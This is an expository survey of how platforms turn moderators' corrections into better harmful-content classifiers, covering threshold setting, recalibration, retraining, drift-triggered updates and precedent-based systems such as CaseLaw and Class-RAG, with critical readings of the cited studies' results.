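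Human review adds a second threshold. Let p be the probability that a post is harmful, M the loss from leaving up a harmful post, F the loss from removing a harmless one, and R the loss from reviewing a post. If reviewers are always right, review has the lowest expected loss when p is between R/M and 1 − R/F. If M is 10, F is 5 and R is 0.5, the platform leaves up posts with p below 0.05, removes those above 0.9 and sends the rest to reviewers. In practice R rises when reviewers are busy, so Lykouris and Weng use the length of the review queue to set how many posts join it.

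The same reasoning can compare whole classifiers. Hu uses the formula

average cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate,

where π is the share of harmful posts and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The table applies it to two of Hu's models and to a system that never flags anything, with 3% of posts harmful.

| System | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Cost if λ = 1 | Cost if λ = 10 |
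|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 100% | 0.03 | 0.30 |

If a missed harmful post and a false alarm are equally bad, both models do worse than flagging nothing, because 97% of posts are harmless and the models flag more of these than harmful ones. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, Qwen is the best choice. These results use the models' default decisions, and a higher threshold would lower either model's false-alarm rate.

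A threshold that would be right for calibrated scores can be badly wrong for the scores a classifier actually produces. Messoudi and Mansar set limits on the share of harmful items among those a system lets through, then compared ways of choosing the threshold. They tested 47 combinations of model and dataset, covering moderation, AI safety and document search, at six limits from 5% to 50%.

The simplest rule was to set the threshold equal to the limit, which is safe if the scores are calibrated. This rule exceeded the limit in 42% of measurable cases. On one moderation dataset with a limit of 15%, 20.8% of the items that Jev let through were harmful. On another, the rule was too strict and let through only 68.7% of harmless items, when a better threshold could have let through 96.8% within the limit.

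Choosing the threshold that worked best on a labelled sample broke the limit in 51.7% of cases, though usually by much less. That threshold had met the limit on the sample partly by luck. The Learn Then Test method guards against this. It starts with strict thresholds and, for each one, calculates the probability that the sample would contain so few harmful items among those let through if the true share were exactly at the limit. If the probability is 10% or less, the method accepts the threshold and tries a looser one. Otherwise it stops. Thresholds chosen this way broke the limit in 7.8% of cases.

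However, the method often finds no acceptable threshold, as happened in 129 of 282 cases. It needs a sample of at least 45 let-through items to establish a 5% limit and 230 for a 1% limit, even if none of those items is harmful. The limits in this test were also loose for ordinary traffic. If 3% of posts are harmful, a platform could meet a 5% limit by letting everything through, so it would need a much tighter limit and a larger sample.

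### What no threshold can fix

Like moving a threshold, all the adjustments to a single score so far keep posts in the same order, apart from ties.

Suppose two posts contain the same slur. In one, a stranger uses it as an insult, and the classifier gives the post a score of 0.70. In the other, a member of the targeted group greets friends with it and adds some swearing, and the classifier gives the post 0.85.

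| Threshold | Insult (0.70) | Friendly greeting (0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | Removed | Wrongly removed |
| Between 0.70 and 0.85 | Wrongly kept | Wrongly removed |
| Above 0.85 | Wrongly kept | Kept |

Recalibration with a = 0.5 and b = −1 would change the scores to 0.36 and 0.47, but the greeting would still rank above the insult, so no threshold classifies both posts correctly. To separate them, the platform needs information that this score does not contain.

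Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) encountered this limit in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* when they applied a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments to Reddit. Even at a threshold of 0.93, its precision was only 0.58, or about two false positives for every three correct flags. One false positive was a comment by a Pakistani gamer complaining about a ban for using a slur against Pakistanis.

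### How Meta combines several scores

Other classifiers are one source of extra information. Meta has many risk models, some trained on reviewers' past decisions and some written by hand, and a score of 0.9 from one may be much less reliable than 0.9 from another. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta uses human reviews to put the scores on a common scale. The system is a contextual bandit, a program that chooses an action based on the details of each case and gets feedback only on the action it chose. Here the action is sending a post to a reviewer, so the system never learns the true severity of posts that nobody reviews.

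For each risk model, the system divides the scores into ranges and gives each range a multiplier. It estimates the multiplier by regression from reviewed posts:

β = Σ(x × y) / Σ(x²),

where x is the model's score and y the severity that the reviewer found, with zero for a harmless post. Suppose a hate-speech model gives a post 0.9 and the multiplier for that range is 4, while a nudity model gives it 0.95 with a multiplier of 2. The predicted severities are 3.6 and 1.9, and the system uses the higher one. If reviewers start to find that the hate-speech model's high scores are mostly wrong, its multiplier falls.

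The system also adds a bonus to multipliers that it has estimated from few reviews, so that it tries new or neglected risk models. It updates the estimates every five minutes and gives older reviews less weight. This lets Meta respond to new kinds of abuse without retraining. After the European football championship final in 2021, people attacked black players with emojis that are harmless in other contexts. Meta quickly wrote a risk model for posts that combined those emojis with talk of football, and human reviews determined its weight.

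In a live test in August 2021, reviewers handled about 964,000 posts chosen by the new system and 1.18 million chosen by the old one, which used a single model for all violations. Meta measured the value of each review as the post's severity multiplied by its predicted future views plus a constant. The new system raised total value by 13% with the same number of reviewers. Meta estimated that the old system would have needed 780,000 more hours of review a year to match it.

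This is rare evidence from a live platform, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the true gain could be very small. The test also changed several things at once, including the number of risk models, so it can't show how much the frequent updates contributed. The bonus resembles the optimistic estimates that failed in Lykouris and Weng's simulation.

Unlike a single recalibration curve, this system can change the order of posts. But its only inputs are the scores, so if every risk model gives the insult the same score as the greeting, the system will predict the same severity for both.

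### Letting moderators say where to trust the classifier

Moderators often know which kinds of post a classifier handles well. In conditional delegation, they write this down as rules instead of correcting posts one at a time. Lai and colleagues used keywords as the rules. The classifier may act on a post only if the post contains a keyword the moderator listed and the classifier predicts that the post is toxic. Posts without a listed keyword stay up or go to another process.

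The researchers recruited 240 crowdworkers and asked each to write at least ten rules. Half worked with Wikipedia comments similar to the classifier's training data, and half with Reddit comments, on which the classifier performed much worse. Most could search for a word and see how the classifier had labelled the matching comments. Some also saw which words had influenced its decisions. A comparison group had no classifier and wrote ordinary keyword rules that flagged every comment containing a listed word.

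On both sites, adding people's rules made the classifier more precise. On Wikipedia, the combination also beat ordinary keyword rules. A word like "you" is useless as an ordinary rule, but the classifier could often distinguish attacks containing it from other comments. On Reddit, the combination was no better than ordinary rules because a few slurs were already strong evidence of toxicity, so the classifier added little.

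Explanations helped people write rules faster but did not improve the results. On Reddit, a list of the words that most often influenced the classifier made the combined rules less precise than ordinary ones. The list seems to have steered people towards common swear words, which also appear in harmless Reddit comments.

The method improves precision by making the classifier cover less, and the experiment did not measure how many toxic comments fell outside the rules. The participants were also not moderators. Still, the method addresses a real problem. When the researchers ran a version of their classifier in one Reddit community, the moderators asked them to turn it off because it produced too many false positives.

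A keyword rule can't distinguish the insult from the friendly greeting either, since both posts contain the slur. But moderators who know the classifier confuses the two can leave the slur off the keyword list and have people judge those posts.

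## Retraining the classifier on corrected labels

Unlike recalibration and keyword rules, retraining can teach the classifier to score the insult above the friendly greeting that contains the same slur, if the new training data include enough corrected posts of both kinds. Retraining can also make the classifier worse at things it used to do well, so each cycle needs checks to detect this before release.

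### One retraining cycle

The team first collects the corrections and records how each one arose. According to Gao and colleagues, Pinterest stores the model version, the score, the threshold, the reviewer's decision, and whether the item reached a person because of its score or through an audit. Without that last detail, nobody can tell later which labels reflect normal traffic.

The next step is to handle duplicates and conflicts. If 500 accounts post the same insult during a raid, 500 copies of one moderator's decision can dominate the batch. Copies that appear in both the training and test data also make the new model look better than it is. When two people label the same text differently, someone has to settle the conflict. In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) had people write German posts to fool a hate-speech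 classifier. They found 34 duplicates among the 2,209 posts from the first round. Second annotators disputed 208 of the remaining labels, and one of the researchers decided those cases.

The team then mixes the corrections with older training data. A few thousand corrections can have little effect among hundreds of thousands of older labels, so some teams repeat them. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 468,928 older labels and repeated one batch of about 8,000 new ones 100 times. The resulting model scored about two points higher on the next round of posts than one trained without the repetition.

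After training, the new model has to outperform the deployed one on posts that neither has seen. Gao and colleagues test each candidate on the following month's items, using a threshold they chose on the current month's, because a deployed model also has to classify posts written after its training. Vidgen and colleagues found that their classifier did well on test posts by annotators whose other posts were in the training data, but substantially worse on posts by annotators with none there. A platform can guard against this problem by keeping some moderators' decisions out of the training data altogether.

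A candidate that passes can then run in shadow mode, scoring live traffic without taking action. Pinterest ran its first model this way for three weeks before release. If a released model performs poorly, the team rolls back to the old one. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) points out that a model may depend on particular data transformations and search indexes, and recommends restoring the whole configuration. For a harmful-content classifier, that includes the threshold and any calibration curve.

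### Training only on errors

Training a classifier only on the posts it got wrong can make it worse. When Gao and colleagues tried this, Pinterest's model began to rank items backwards. Goldzycher and colleagues' results show that a one-sided batch can damage a hate-speech classifier even when the older data stay in the training set.

In one round, the classifier labelled 8,056 of a million sentences from German newspapers as hateful. Annotators checked 3,227 of these, starting with the highest-scoring, and nearly all were harmless. Moderators who work through a review queue and approve false positives produce similar data. In another round, annotators checked German translations of English posts that the classifier had misjudged, and about three-quarters of the resulting posts were hateful.

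The researchers added 800 posts to the original training data, either from a single round or from all four combined. They tested each new model on HateCheck, a collection of short artificial posts grouped by type. The table shows the share of these posts each model classified correctly.

| Type of test post | Original model | Plus 800 almost all harmless | Plus 800 mostly hateful | Plus 800 from all rounds |
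|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | 93.6% | 66.5% | 99.3% | 86.5% |
| Implied insults to a group | 74.5% | 43.5% | 97.9% | 77.9% |
| Neutral statements that name a group | 35.7% | 80.7% | 4.3% | 90.7% |
| Posts that quote hate to condemn it | 29.0% | 54.8% | 32.2% | 81.9% |
| All types | 76.8% | 74.7% | 78.0% | 86.6% |

After retraining on the harmless corrections, the model learned not to flag neutral statements but missed a third of direct threats. The mostly hateful batch had the opposite effect. The share of hateful posts can't fully explain these results, because adding 800 posts from the fourth round, which was 39% hateful, cut the detection of direct threats to 56%. Variety seems to matter as well as balance, and only the combined batch improved the overall result by much.

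A classifier can also get worse at recognizing one kind of harmful content because the new batch has no examples of it. Training on new posts changes the weights the classifier used for old ones, and the resulting loss of skill is called catastrophic forgetting. In *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems*, Senarath and Purohit (2025) measured it on Civil Comments, a large set of labelled comments from news sites. They trained a model on comments about religion, then gender, then race or ethnicity, then sexuality, then disability, and tested it on all five.

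When the researchers trained the model only on new comments in each round, its final score was 61 on a measure of how well it ranked comments, where 50 is chance. When they mixed in comments from a store of 500 older ones, it scored about 84. The average fall from each topic's best score was 33 points without the store and 5 with it. The test exaggerates the drop an ordinary platform would see, because the model had to identify the topic as well as the harm, and each batch left out the earlier topics. On a dataset with much smaller batches, the store raised the score by only two to five points, and the model stayed close to chance.

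Senarath and Purohit raised the score further, to about 86, by replacing some words in the stored comments with related words from Wiktionary, an online dictionary that covers slang. Choosing replacements at random worked almost as well as choosing ones that fit the meaning, so the benefit probably came mostly from the added variety. The method is useful for a platform that can't keep many old posts for privacy reasons.

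### Posts written to fool the classifier

Vidgen and colleagues had people look for a classifier's errors rather than wait for them to turn up, as platforms usually do. This method is called adversarial data collection. They started with a classifier trained on 11 public datasets. Over four rounds, 20 trained annotators wrote posts they expected the classifier to misjudge, and other annotators checked the labels. After each round, the researchers trained a new model on data that included the latest posts. From the second round on, half of the posts were small edits of other posts that reversed the correct label, such as changing the target of an attack from "black people" to "the local council". The final dataset had 41,255 posts, 54% of them hateful.

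The table lists the model that the annotators faced in each round. The last column combines each model's precision and recall on test posts from round 4, which none of these models had trained on.

| Round | Share of new posts that fooled the model | Score on round 4 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 60.9 |
| 2 | 34.3% | 60.9 |
| 3 | 27.8% | 74.8 |
| 4 | 27.7% | 76.0 |

The large improvement came with the third model, the first trained on the small edits. The fooling rate understates the progress because the annotators were also getting better at fooling the models. On HateCheck, accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the fourth. But the researchers had given the annotators a list of known weaknesses to exploit, and HateCheck tests many of the same weaknesses.

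The fourth model did badly on ordinary posts. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew random samples from all tweets posted on 21 September 2022 and had three people label each tweet. They measured performance with average precision, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds on a scale from 0 to 100. The fourth model scored 98.7 on HateCheck but 4.2 on the English tweets, while Perspective scored 95.1 and 10.1. About 0.4% of the English tweets were hateful, so ranking them at random would score about 0.4.

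Part of the gap may come from different definitions. Tonneau and colleagues counted attacks on political groups as hate, and these were common in the English sample, whereas Vidgen's annotators focused on groups such as women, black people and Muslims. Classifiers in general also gave high scores to tweets that were rude but not hateful. But training on adversarial posts doesn't necessarily make a model bad at ordinary ones. The German model trained on Goldzycher's posts scored 19.3 on German tweets, about the same as Perspective and far above the other four open German models. A high score on difficult, hand-written posts is poor evidence of how a classifier will perform on live traffic, so a team that has saved its classifier's worst mistakes as a test set still needs a random sample.

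### Deciding when to retrain

Platforms can retrain a classifier on a schedule or when monitoring detects a change in the traffic. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested the second approach. Its system compares a recent batch of comments with an older one and updates the model if any of several measures has changed too much.

In the main test, they trained a small language model on earlier Civil Comments and treated 6,500 comments from 2017 as the new traffic. One measure, which they call global drift, compared how often short sequences of characters appeared in each batch. Others tracked the model's scores, its errors, and attacks on identity groups, which the dataset already labeled. They measured uncertainty with entropy, which, like p × (1 − p), is highest at a score of 0.5.

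| Measure | Change | Trigger level | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global drift | 0.078 | 0.30 | No |
| Share of comments attacking an identity group | +3.3 points | 0.5 points | Yes |
| Average identity-attack score | +0.031 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Average uncertainty | +0.007 | 0.03 | No |
| Average toxicity score | −0.001 | 0.03 | No |
| Share of comments that were toxic but missed | +1.2 points | 0.5 points | Yes |

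Attacks on identity groups had become more common and the model was missing more toxic comments, but the global measure did not trigger an update and the model's average toxicity score had hardly moved. A platform that monitored only the overall mix of language, or only its classifier's scores, would not have detected either change.

This is a good reason to track harms to particular groups separately, but the trigger level made the comparison too favorable to separate tracking. In a second test, Xin and colleagues trained the model on Jigsaw's toxic-comment data and then switched to DynaHate, the posts that Vidgen's annotators had written to fool classifiers. Global drift reached 0.28, still below the trigger level. A trigger level that misses such a drastic change is too high, and a lower one might have caught the change in Civil Comments too. Both tests involved real changes, so they can't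 show how often the system would call for an update when nothing had changed.

The measures that did trigger in the main test depend on human labels. The researchers already had these labels, but a platform would need people to label a fresh sample for both toxicity and identity attacks. A regular random audit could supply the labels if reviewers record the kind of harm as well as the decision.

### Choosing the posts for an update

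When an update was due, DriftGuard trained the model on 800 recent comments. The target was 280 toxic comments with low scores, 200 that attacked identity groups and that the model was likely to miss, 200 harmless ones with high scores and 120 with uncertain scores. The researchers compared this "hard mix" with training on 800 random comments, balanced between toxic and harmless, and with not updating the model. To save computing time, they left most of the model's weights fixed and trained a small set of added ones, a technique called LoRA. They averaged the results over three runs.

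| Update | Civil Comments, recall | Civil Comments, accuracy | DynaHate, recall | DynaHate, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 81.5% | 71.1% | 55.7% |
| 800 random, balanced | 85.0% | 82.4% | 81.7% | 58.6% |
| 800 hard mix | 87.8% | 83.3% | 85.2% | 60.1% |

On Civil Comments, the hard mix raised recall by about three points while the share of harmless comments that the model flagged stayed at roughly a fifth.

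The improvement on DynaHate is smaller than it looks. About 55% of the test posts were toxic, so a program that flagged every post would be 55% accurate. The reported figures imply that the updated model flagged about 71% of harmless posts, up from 63%. A measure that weights both classes equally barely changed, from 0.533 to 0.534, so the update mainly made the model more likely to flag posts.

A new threshold could explain much of this gain. The researchers set the original model's threshold on the old data, but set the updated models' thresholds on recent data, aiming for 85% recall. They did not test the original model with a threshold set on recent data, which would have shown how much of the gain required retraining. The comparison between the hard mix and the random comments is fairer because they set both updated models' thresholds the same way.

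The hard mix also requires labelling more than the 800 comments it contains, because someone has to label low-scoring comments to find the toxic ones. In the DynaHate test, the system drew on a pool of 3,000 labelled posts, half for setting the threshold and half for choosing the 800. A platform would have to pay for all 3,000 labels or find likely misses another way, such as through user reports.

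### KuaiMod and feedback from viewers

The Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou uses its viewers' reactions to find cases for retraining. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the platform's system, KuaiMod, a vision-language model that judges each video from its images, title, speech, on-screen text and viewers' comments. Its developers first trained it on 24,562 labelled videos, with written reasoning that a larger model had generated and people had checked.

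They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on a right and a wrong answer to the same case to make the right one more probable relative to the wrong one. The wrong answers came mainly from the model's own mistakes. This step raised accuracy in the offline test from 87.4% to 92.4%.

KuaiMod keeps learning after release, in a process that Lu and colleagues call reinforcement learning from user feedback. The reward is a lower rate of user reports. The system provisionally labels popular and highly rated videos as acceptable, and videos with many reports, many dislikes or mostly negative comments as violations. When the model's label differs from the provisional one, people review the video and decide which is right. If they choose the model's label over the viewers', the larger model writes an explanation of why the video might upset people without breaking a rule,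 and KuaiMod trains on that too. A few hundred cases are enough for an update, so Kuaishou can retrain daily.

The offline benchmark has 1,000 videos, 422 of them violations. KuaiMod found 84.6% of the violations, and 97.0% of the videos it flagged were violations. Its overall accuracy was 92.4%. The next best system, another vision-language model trained on the same videos, reached 82.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 76.2%. But the benchmark is easier than real traffic. The acceptable videos came from a queue of high-quality videos with no user reports and almost no dislikes, while the violations came from videos that viewers had reported or disliked heavily. Lu and colleagues also kept only videos on which the annotators agreed.

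In the online test, KuaiMod checked videos with more than five reports and stopped the platform from promoting those it judged to be violations. User reports fell by 24% on one Kuaishou service and 19% on another, while the number of daily users hardly changed. The drop shows that viewers saw fewer videos they wanted to report, but not how many of the demoted videos broke a rule. Since the system acted only on videos that people were already reporting, demoting harmless ones would also have reduced reports. The test compared the service with and without KuaiMod, so it can't isolate the effect of the daily updates.

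A report-based reward improves when the platform hides a harmless video that many people dislike, but not when it removes a hateful one that nobody reports. Human review catches some of these cases, but only where the model and the viewers disagree. If viewers attack a harmless video by someone from an unpopular minority and the model also classifies it as a violation, there is no disagreement, so nobody reviews the video as a possible mistake. The model also uses the comments as input, so hostile ones can make it more likely to misclassify the video. The benchmark can't measure this risk because almost nobody disliked its acceptable videos.

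### When the policy changes

A correct label can become wrong when a platform changes its rules. Suppose a platform that used to remove every post containing a slur decides to let members of the targeted group use it with each other. Its records include 1,500 friendly posts that moderators correctly removed under the old rule. Since the change, moderators have approved 300 similar posts. If the platform retrains on everything, the old labels outnumber the new ones five to one, and the classifier keeps flagging these posts. Mixing in older data to protect against forgetting makes this worse.

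Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-as-Prompt* that relabelling the old posts, the obvious remedy, is often impractical. Goldzycher and colleagues managed it because they had only 2,175 posts at the time. After their first round, they decided to count migrants as a protected group only if they belonged to a group that had historically been marginalised or discriminated against in German-speaking countries. An expert then recorded which group each post targeted and changed the labels group by group.

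A platform that stores the target, rule and policy version with every correction can find the affected labels in the same way. Without such records, it has to search for those labels by keyword or similarity. *Case as Judge* (2026) searches a precedent library this way, and moderators can relabel the affected cases there without retraining the model.

Models that read the policy as input can also learn from old labels, because those labels stay correct as long as the training data pair them with the old policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained their model on the same content with opposite labels under contradictory policies, so that it could get both right only by applying the policy it was given. While preparing the policies, they also labelled content under two versions of each one and had people review only the items whose labels differed. They did this to find unclear wording, but a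 platform could use the same comparison after a policy change to identify old labels that need review.

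## Storing corrections as precedents or written instructions

A platform can store corrections outside the model and have the system consult them when it judges a new post. People can look up and change these corrections later, which they can't do once retraining has blended them into the model's weights. Suppose a moderator approves a friendly greeting that contains a slur. The platform can save the greeting as a labelled case that helps decide similar posts, or show it to a language model as an example in the prompt. It can also add a sentence to the written policy allowing members of a group to use slurs about themselves with each other. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Class-RAG* that a new case takes effect within minutes or hours, while retraining usually takes days or weeks.

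### How CaseLaw decides by precedent

A precedent library stores past posts with their human labels, and a moderation system consults it when judging a new post. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu that bases its decisions entirely on the stored cases.

First, a model called NoteCap writes a description of the post in a fixed format. It quotes six to eight suspicious sentences or fragments, then adds a summary of the main claim, the topic, the subtopic and the type of expression, such as a complaint. Other software transcribes speech and reads any text in images. An embedding model then turns the description into a list of numbers, so descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. Neither model changes when the policy changes.

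The system finds the 16 stored cases whose numbers are closest to the new post's. Each case has a label, a reason for the label and its own threshold, and it votes only if

similarity between post and case ≥ the case's threshold.

The post gets the label with the most votes, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case meets its threshold, the post goes to a person. Suppose nine of the 16 cases nearest to a new greeting meet their thresholds. If six of the nine are approved greetings and three are insults, the post stays up, and a moderator who disagrees can read the nine cases to see why.

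The developers set each case's threshold by trying several values on labelled posts and weighing the violations caught against the safe posts flagged. Cases of implied hostility get higher thresholds because many harmless posts resemble them.

CaseLaw's voting rule ignores the order of its labels (safe, low-risk, mid-risk and high-risk). If three cases count toward "safe" and two toward each of the other labels, CaseLaw classifies the post as safe, although six of the nine votes indicate some risk.

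Much of CaseLaw's accuracy comes from the descriptions NoteCap writes of posts. In a test on 2,000 posts, half of them safe, precision and recall were 64% to 69% when the system embedded the raw post, 72% to 75% when it embedded an ordinary summary, and 85% to 88% when it embedded NoteCap's description. Lu and colleagues call the method "training-free", but only the policy updates require no training. They trained NoteCap on 100,000 annotated posts.

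### Seeding, auditing and relabelling the library

Twenty senior moderators label the first cases in five rounds. In each round, a random 10% of the labels go through double-blind review, and the moderators revise the batch unless agreement exceeds 95%.

Later cases come from the moderation log. They stay in a separate store, which the system does not search, until moderators check a sample from each batch. A batch can enter the library if the moderators agree with at least 95% of the sampled labels.

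This test is weak when harmful posts are rare. If 3% of a batch is harmful and the log labels every post safe, 97% of the labels are still right and the batch will usually pass. A separate check for each label would not fix this, because there would be no posts labelled harmful to check. Moderators would have to look for harmful posts among those labelled safe. If the logged labels are the system's own decisions, the errors that get through also create a feedback loop, because each one makes the system more likely to repeat the mistake on similar posts.

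When the policy changes, moderators look for affected cases by embedding a few posts that the new rule covers and retrieving similar cases, and by searching by keyword for the people or groups concerned. They then change the labels and reasons, and the system records each change. The platform that decided to allow friendly uses of a slur could relabel its 1,500 old removals this way. Any that the moderators missed would still count toward removing similar posts. A relabelled case may also need a new threshold, because the old one was set for its old label.

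### A policy change on 50,000 posts

Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw using 50,000 posts that moderators had rated by how strongly they set men and women against each other. The researchers introduced four exemptions, including one for posts about missing someone and one for factual accounts of a single person's behaviour. The exemptions lowered the risk level of 10,000 posts. The researchers built the library from the 40,000 posts in the training set and used another 5,000 as the test set.

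The main baselines were a fine-tuned language model alone and Class-RAG, which adds similar cases to a fine-tuned language model's input. The table averages the results over the four risk levels.

| System | Precision, old policy | Recall, old policy | Precision, new policy | Recall, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 83.9% | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% | 78.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
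| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 76.6% | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| Model with a fixed set of cases | 64.9% | 64.9% | 54.1% | 53.8% |

CaseLaw's lead over the fine-tuned model grew from about 7 points to more than 17. The significance of this increase depends on whether the other systems also received the revised labels. The researchers updated CaseLaw's library and deliberately left the fixed set of cases unchanged. They do not say whether they retrained the fine-tuned model or relabelled Class-RAG's library.

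The fine-tuned model performed as we would expect if nobody had retrained it after the policy changed. A model that labeled about 77% of posts correctly under the old policy would still be right on about 77% of the 80% whose labels did not change, or about 62% of all posts. It would also be right on a few more posts where its old mistake happened to match the new label. The fine-tuned model's actual precision and recall were about 65%.

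The results under the old policy therefore better show how the methods compare when all of them have current labels. Under that policy, CaseLaw scored about 7 points higher than the fine-tuned model and 5 points higher than Class-RAG. Its leads were similar, at about 8 and 5 points, on CoPro, a public dataset of safe and unsafe prompts with no policy change. Even these gaps may be partly due to the extra annotated posts used for NoteCap.

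CaseLaw's small decline shows that relabelling works. But if the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 training posts needed new labels, and a platform could use the same labels to retrain a classifier. CaseLaw therefore avoids the training and redeployment, but not the labelling. The benchmark also already included the revised labels, so the test could not measure how many affected cases moderators would miss if they had to search for them.

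### Duplicates, common labels and old cases

Near-identical cases can turn one labelling error into many votes. If a moderator mistakenly approves 16 copies of the same insult at once, the classifier may retrieve all 16 as precedents for the next copy, producing a unanimous vote to keep it.

Lu and colleagues found that when three-quarters of the cases in a library of 40,000 had near-duplicates, a combined measure of precision and recall fell from 83.8 to 69.5. That library still contained 17,240 distinct groups of cases, yet it scored lower than a library of only 5,000 cases (72.3), so duplicates evidently do more harm than just taking up room that distinct cases could fill. A platform could keep one case from each group or count each group as one vote.

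Common labels can also outvote rare ones because more of their cases lie near any given post. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the combined measure fell to 69.3, and recall for the worst-detected label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. Ordinary traffic is far more uneven. At the rate of harm that Majumdar and colleagues found in random Bluesky posts, a library that stored every decision would hold about 36 safe posts for each harmful one.

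Balancing the library avoids this problem, but CaseLaw would still be less precise on ordinary traffic than in its tests. On 5,000 validation posts, it correctly classified 94.9% of the posts that carried some risk and 89.0% of the safe ones. The reported precision implies that about three-quarters of the 5,000 posts carried some risk. If only 3% did and the error rates stayed the same, about one in five flags would be correct.

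Stored cases can become outdated even if the policy stays the same. In 2021, people used ordinary emojis to attack black footballers. A case library built before then would have contained many approved posts with those emojis, and a system relying on them might have left the abuse up. CaseLaw sends a post to a person only when no stored case is similar enough, and the abusive posts might have been too similar to approved ones to trigger this.

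### Showing cases to a language model

Class-RAG, which Chen and colleagues developed at Meta, gives similar cases to a language model as evidence instead of counting them as votes. For each new text, it retrieves the two most similar safe cases and the two most similar unsafe ones, each with a short explanation. The language model, which is trained to use such examples, then gives the probability that the text is unsafe. Because the system always retrieves two cases of each kind, a common label can't outnumber a rare one among the examples.

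Chen and colleagues tested it on prompts for image generators, not social media posts. On one unfamiliar dataset, adding 1,691 cases without retraining raised the score from 0.229 to 0.791 on a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds. In a version of the test that included misspellings and other disguises, 212 cases produced about 60% of the average gain. However, the added cases came from the same sources as the test prompts, and all the safe prompts in this dataset were photo captions, so the model may have learned mainly that photo captions are safe.

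Another experiment suggests that some corrections have much less effect than others. Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library and removed the explanations. The model then changed its decision on 99.5% of the safe prompts, calling them unsafe, but on only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to the underlying model's safety training.

Resistance to wrong labels is useful, but it could also block correct ones. When a moderator approves a false positive, the stored case has to change the model's output from harmful to safe. Class-RAG may therefore learn more readily from removals than from approvals. This may also explain its fall in the CaseLaw test, where the new policy only lowered risk levels. Class-RAG might have resisted many of those changes even with an updated library. CaseLaw has no such resistance because it only counts the labels.

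Past decisions don't help every model. Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev and Laya, an open-source model of the same type. They gave each model a full set of written rules, with and without five similar past decisions, and asked it to name the rule a post broke or decide that the post broke none.

| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and cases | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
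| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Wider set of Reddit communities | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Jev improved in all three tests. Laya clearly improved only on Facebook's policy, where it still chose the right answer less than a sixth of the time. In a separate test on offensive tweets, similar cases made Laya worse at ranking offensive posts above harmless ones. A platform therefore needs to test its own model with and without cases before relying on them.

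The choice of cases matters too. For implied hate speech, *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that randomly chosen examples barely helped, while examples chosen to suit each post helped much more. On Bluesky, however, Majumdar and colleagues found that typical examples of each kind of violation worked best, and that the most similar past decisions gave the worst results because models flagged too many posts.

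The likely reason is that their prompts had no similar safe posts. For each new post, the researchers retrieved ten similar examples of each type of violation, but the only safe examples were ten posts from organisations such as news outlets and universities. A rude-looking but harmless post would therefore appear beside rude posts that Bluesky had labelled and safe posts that looked nothing like it. Class-RAG avoids this by also retrieving similar safe cases. A platform can do this only if it keeps a record of the posts its moderators approve.

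With typical examples, the best model scored 0.59 on a combined measure of precision and recall for random posts, compared with 0.60 when given the written policy instead. The examples also made prompts longer, which made one open model more than six times slower and roughly tripled the cost of using the leading commercial models. These prompts contained about a hundred posts, many with images, so four short text cases would cost far less.

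Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* that language-model moderators tend to move towards a reviewer's stated view, whether it is right or wrong.

### Turning cases into written rules

A written rule can cover many cases in one sentence. Mou and Wu (2026), in *CHAIRO*, used language models to write such rules. They first trained a model to compare each post with similar labelled posts. A second model then wrote a rule from each post and its comparisons, and the researchers trained the first model again on the rules and the reasoning behind them.

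CHAIRO scored 89.2 on a combined measure of precision and recall. A system that retrieved cases, wrote a rule from them and put the rule in the prompt scored 86.9. Training on rules written from single posts gave 84.7, so comparing cases seems to produce more useful rules. But CHAIRO's advantage over the retrieval system came from two rounds of training. Its comparisons are stored in its weights instead of a library, so a new correction has no effect until the next round. The retrieval system may be the better choice for a platform that wants same-day corrections, despite its lower score.

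The rules also helped a model that had not trained on them, raising its score from 74.3 to 88.7. This is weaker evidence that the rules are general than it seems, because a rule may only give the verdict on one post. In Mou and Wu's example, a comment defends discrimination against people with low exam scores, and the "rule" is that the example indirectly discriminates against a group. A model that receives this rule can copy the answer without learning anything it could apply to other posts.

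People can write more general rules if they explain their corrections and test the rules on similar posts. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025) describes a tool for this, which generates posts that the current instruction may handle badly. When the user marks a wrong decision and gives a reason, the tool generates similar posts for the user to label, suggests a new instruction and tests it on all the examples collected so far.

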